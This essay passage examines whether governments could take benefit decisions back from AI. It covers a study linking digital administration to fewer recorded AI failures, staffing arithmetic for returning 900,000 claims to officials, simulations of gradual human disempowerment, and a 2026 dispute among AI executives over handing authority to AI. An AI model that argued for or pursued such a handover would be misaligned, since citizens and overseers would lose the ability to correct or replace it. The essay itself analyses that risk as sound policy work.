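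Niu also tests one implication of the theory, that AI failures are less likely to become public when administration is more digital. The data cover ten rich democracies from 2016 to 2024, with 80 observations, one per country per year. For each observation, Niu checked whether any incident appeared in the AI Incident Database, a collection of publicly reported failures. Niu then compared the result with the country's score the year before on a United Nations index of online government services. When a country's score rose by 0.1 on a scale from 0 to 1, the chance of any recorded incident fell by about 10 percentage points. The score had no clear relationship with the number of incidents per head. Niu reads this as a sign that digital administration keeps failures from reaching the public in the first place.

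The evidence is weak. The main estimate is not statistically significant by the usual standard. A second method gives a result that is, but it uses only six countries because the other four had incidents either every year or never. The UN publishes its index every two years, so the yearly scores cannot all be new measurements. The database also includes failures by private companies, such as accidents involving self-driving cars, which a better government website would be unlikely to conceal.

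Even a much stronger correlation would leave the main question open, as Niu acknowledges. Few recorded failures may mean that a capable government catches mistakes before they hurt anyone, or that a government hides them. Niu points out that Robodebt and the Dutch childcare affair both happened in countries with excellent digital services, and that the harm built up for years with little publicity. These two scandals show that a lack of recorded failures can be misleading, but not how often it is. Niu also blames Robodebt's algorithm for shielding the cabinet from the policy's effects, although the Royal Commission found that officials had misled the cabinet about the policy from the beginning.

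Random checks can show whether appeals have fallen because decisions improved or because fewer people are contesting wrong ones. Suppose appeals at the benefits agency fall from 3,000 a year to 1,000 after an update. Reviewers then examine 1,000 randomly chosen refusals, a sample in which they used to find 100 wrong ones. If they now find 30, the decisions have improved. If they still find 100, the agency is wrongly refusing people as often as before, but fewer of them are appealing.

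### Taking back 900,000 decisions

Suppose parliament votes to return all the small claims to officials. The old clerks needed ten minutes for each, but most of them have left, and new recruits working with unfamiliar files might need an hour. At that rate the claims would take 900,000 hours a year, or 563 full-time officials at 1,600 hours each. That is six times as many as the agency would need if it still had experienced clerks. It has twenty reviewers, who are already busy with the larger claims.

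| What officials take back | Claims a year | Hours per claim | Full-time officials needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| All small claims, with experienced clerks | 900,000 | 1/6 | 94 |
| All small claims, with new recruits | 900,000 | 1 | 563 |
| All small claims, after the rules have become more complicated | 900,000 | 3 | 1,688 |
| Only the claims that AI would refuse | 90,000 | 1 | 57 |
| A random 2%, to stay in practice | 18,000 | 1 | 12 |

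Training 563 officials would be a bigger obstacle than paying them. If each costs £40,000 a year, the total is about £22.5 million, less than 2% of what the agency pays out. Training would take longer than finding that money. Suppose a reviewer can teach five recruits at a time and the course lasts six months. If only the twenty reviewers teach, the agency needs three years to train everyone. If new officials start teaching as soon as they qualify, it needs one year, but people with six months' experience would do most of the teaching. Meanwhile, 75,000 small claims arrive every month, and the reviewers could decide only about 2,700 of them, even if they dropped everything else.

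The law may have become harder for people to apply. Once software checks every condition at almost no cost, parliament can keep adding exceptions and special rates without hearing complaints from overworked clerks. After ten years, an official might need three hours to decide a claim without the software. Kulveit and colleagues go further and fear that AI systems could write and interpret laws that people cannot use without AI. In either case, parliament would have to simplify the law before officials could take the work back.

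Records and contracts can also make it harder to return decisions to people. An AI system may store its files as logs that another program can process but that are too long for a person to read in an hour. The supplier may charge for exporting them, or have a right to payment until the end of a ten-year contract. Contract terms that make it easy to switch to another company's AI address many governments' worry about being tied to one supplier, but they don't help officials decide claims themselves. If the tax and permit offices had to bring back human decisions in the same year, they would also compete for the same recruits.

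Past failures give only rough guidance on how hard it would be to take decisions back from AI. The Australian government could stop Robodebt outright because people didn't depend on its debt notices for income. An agency that pays benefits can't stop paying them while it looks for staff. The Dutch compensation scheme gives a better idea of how slowly human casework can grow. More than five years after the Dutch government resigned, the foundation handling most claims for additional damages was completing fewer than half as many a month as it needed to.

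*Policy Myopia as a Mechanism of Gradual Disempowerment in Post-AGI Governance* (Sahoo, 2026) simulates a future government whose human expertise shrinks until rebuilding it is no longer feasible. Reaching that point takes 15 to 20 years without safeguards and 25 to 35 years with some common ones. These figures are for an imaginary government and aren't a forecast, but the idea of a threshold is useful. At the benefits agency, the threshold might come when the last person able to teach the job retires.

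The agency could take back only some of the decisions. Officials could decide just the claims that the AI would refuse, which would take 57 people and would protect the claimants with most to lose. If the AI failed suddenly, the agency could pay every small claim provisionally and check them later. The AI normally refuses 7,500 claims a month, and an approved claim averages about £556, so this would cost an extra £4.2 million a month, or more if dishonest people heard about it. The agency would eventually have to ask for some of that money back, and would need to do so more carefully than the Australian government did.

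Regular practice would do the most to keep officials able to take decisions back from AI. If twelve officials decided a random 2% of small claims by hand, they could keep up the skill, train others in an emergency and show where the AI's decisions differ from theirs. Sahoo similarly proposes reserving some important decisions for people because the ability to make them fades with disuse. An assessor could also ask the agency to switch off its AI in one region for a week and count how many claimants get paid on time, which would be better evidence than a written contingency plan.

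### Slow adoption and limited delegation

Governments may have more time to prepare than these scenarios suggest. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) expect AI to keep improving quickly, but think people and organisations will change more slowly and will set the pace at which society changes. They see institutions as a source of stability but think they need serious reform. They criticise both those who assume superintelligence will overcome every obstacle and those who treat existing organisations as fixed and fit the technology around them. In an earlier essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, *AI as Normal Technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor put AI in the same category as electricity and the internet, which also transformed society without taking it over.

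On this view, procurement rules, courts and cautious managers would slow the automation of a benefits agency, and parliament could use the time to require a fallback. Kapoor and colleagues do not favour slow adoption for its own sake, since they think it can also delay real improvements. They also say that AI does much better on tasks where success is easy to check than on open-ended ones, and report that expert reviewers rejected research papers written by leading AI agents. If administration follows the same pattern, officials will still be deciding whether two people live as a couple long after software has taken over applying the income limit. But that judgement is much easier than writing a good research paper, so the pattern may not hold for long.

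Scholars also disagree about how far automation can go. The worst outcomes that Kulveit and colleagues describe require AI to replace nearly everyone who works for the state. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Social Technology*, Henry Farrell and Cosma Shalizi argue that even human-level AI offers no prospect of a "truly post-human bureaucracy".

Slow change can still be hard to reverse. The Dutch student grants office automated over about thirty years, and by the end it could not easily have gone back to deciding routine cases by hand. Governments can also push their institutions to change faster. The UAE assesses its ministers partly on how quickly they adopt AI agents, which works against the caution that Kapoor and colleagues are counting on.

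Democracies have handed important decisions to unelected bodies before without losing control of them. Judges can overrule ministers, and in many countries central bankers set interest rates that governments dislike. Both powers have limits. A law defines what a central bank is for, its governors serve fixed terms, and parliament can change that law. Judges publish their reasons, and parliament can amend a statute if it dislikes the judges' reading of it.

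The precedent is encouraging for an AI system that works within similar limits, but it doesn't transfer easily. A central bank typically sets interest rates about eight times a year, and thousands of economists outside the bank know enough to say when it is wrong. The benefits agency's AI settles about 2,500 claims a day, and few outsiders see a file. Parliament can also replace a bad governor with one of many other economists, but the state can replace the AI with officials only if it has kept training them.

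### The dispute among AI leaders

In November 2026, the heads of several AI companies argued in public about whether people should hand decisions to AI at all. In *Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency*, a report for the news site Axios, Mills (2026) cited unnamed sources who said some Anthropic employees think humanity will, and in many cases should, hand authority to superintelligent systems. The report also cited earlier remarks by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei. He had said of safety-critical cases that "we really want to turn it over" to AI, but also that there would be many cases where people should stay in charge even if they made worse decisions.

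Executives at rival companies took the other side without naming Anthropic. Alexandr Wang, who leads AI at Meta, wrote that "we should not be okay with a 'handover' of society to AI". Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, said, "I want people to have the agency over the future." He also called a gradual handover a "terrible idea", according to the Newsweek report *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI* (Castro, 2026).

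Amodei replied the same day that it was "absurd" to suggest he wanted people to surrender their free will. He wrote that AI should remain subject to "legitimate democratic processes" and that no gain in efficiency or security would justify giving up "legitimacy or self-determination". He accused his rivals of repeating slogans about human control "without actually doing anything different in their products" (Mills, 2026, *Anthropic CEO pushes back on Axios reporting on AI and free will*). Axios stood by its original story.

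Dean Ball, head of strategic futures at OpenAI, criticised the idea of a handover in a lecture at Harvard in October. He said many people in the industry share a "silent consensus" that AI will come to run governments and companies, which they accept as inevitable rather than good. The Harvard Crimson's *OpenAI Executive Dean Ball Rejects “Silent Consensus” That AI Will Sideline Humans* (2026) quotes him as saying "I despise the silent consensus." Ball argued that people who held this view five or ten years ago would have expected today's AI to cause far more unemployment and disempowerment than it has. But he conceded that if companies run by AI began to beat human competitors, "many foundational tenets of liberalism may well have to go out the window". His published version of the lecture, *The Silent Consensus* (Ball, 2026), gives his personal view, not necessarily OpenAI's.

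All of these people work for companies that sell AI, and they disagree less than the headlines suggest. Amodei mainly distinguishes AI systems that govern society from those that complete a task, such as driving a car or designing a drug. That distinction is hard to apply to administration, because an AI system that takes a benefit claim from application to payment both completes a task and uses the state's power over the claimant. The agency in the example handles 900,000 claims a year this way, using AI that is nowhere near superintelligence.

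His rivals' promises of human control don't settle the matter either, because they leave open which public decisions people should keep. A government that makes the same promise can at least report how many decisions its staff could make without AI. The invented agency, for example, could decide about 2,700 of next month's 75,000 small claims if it had to switch its AI off tomorrow.
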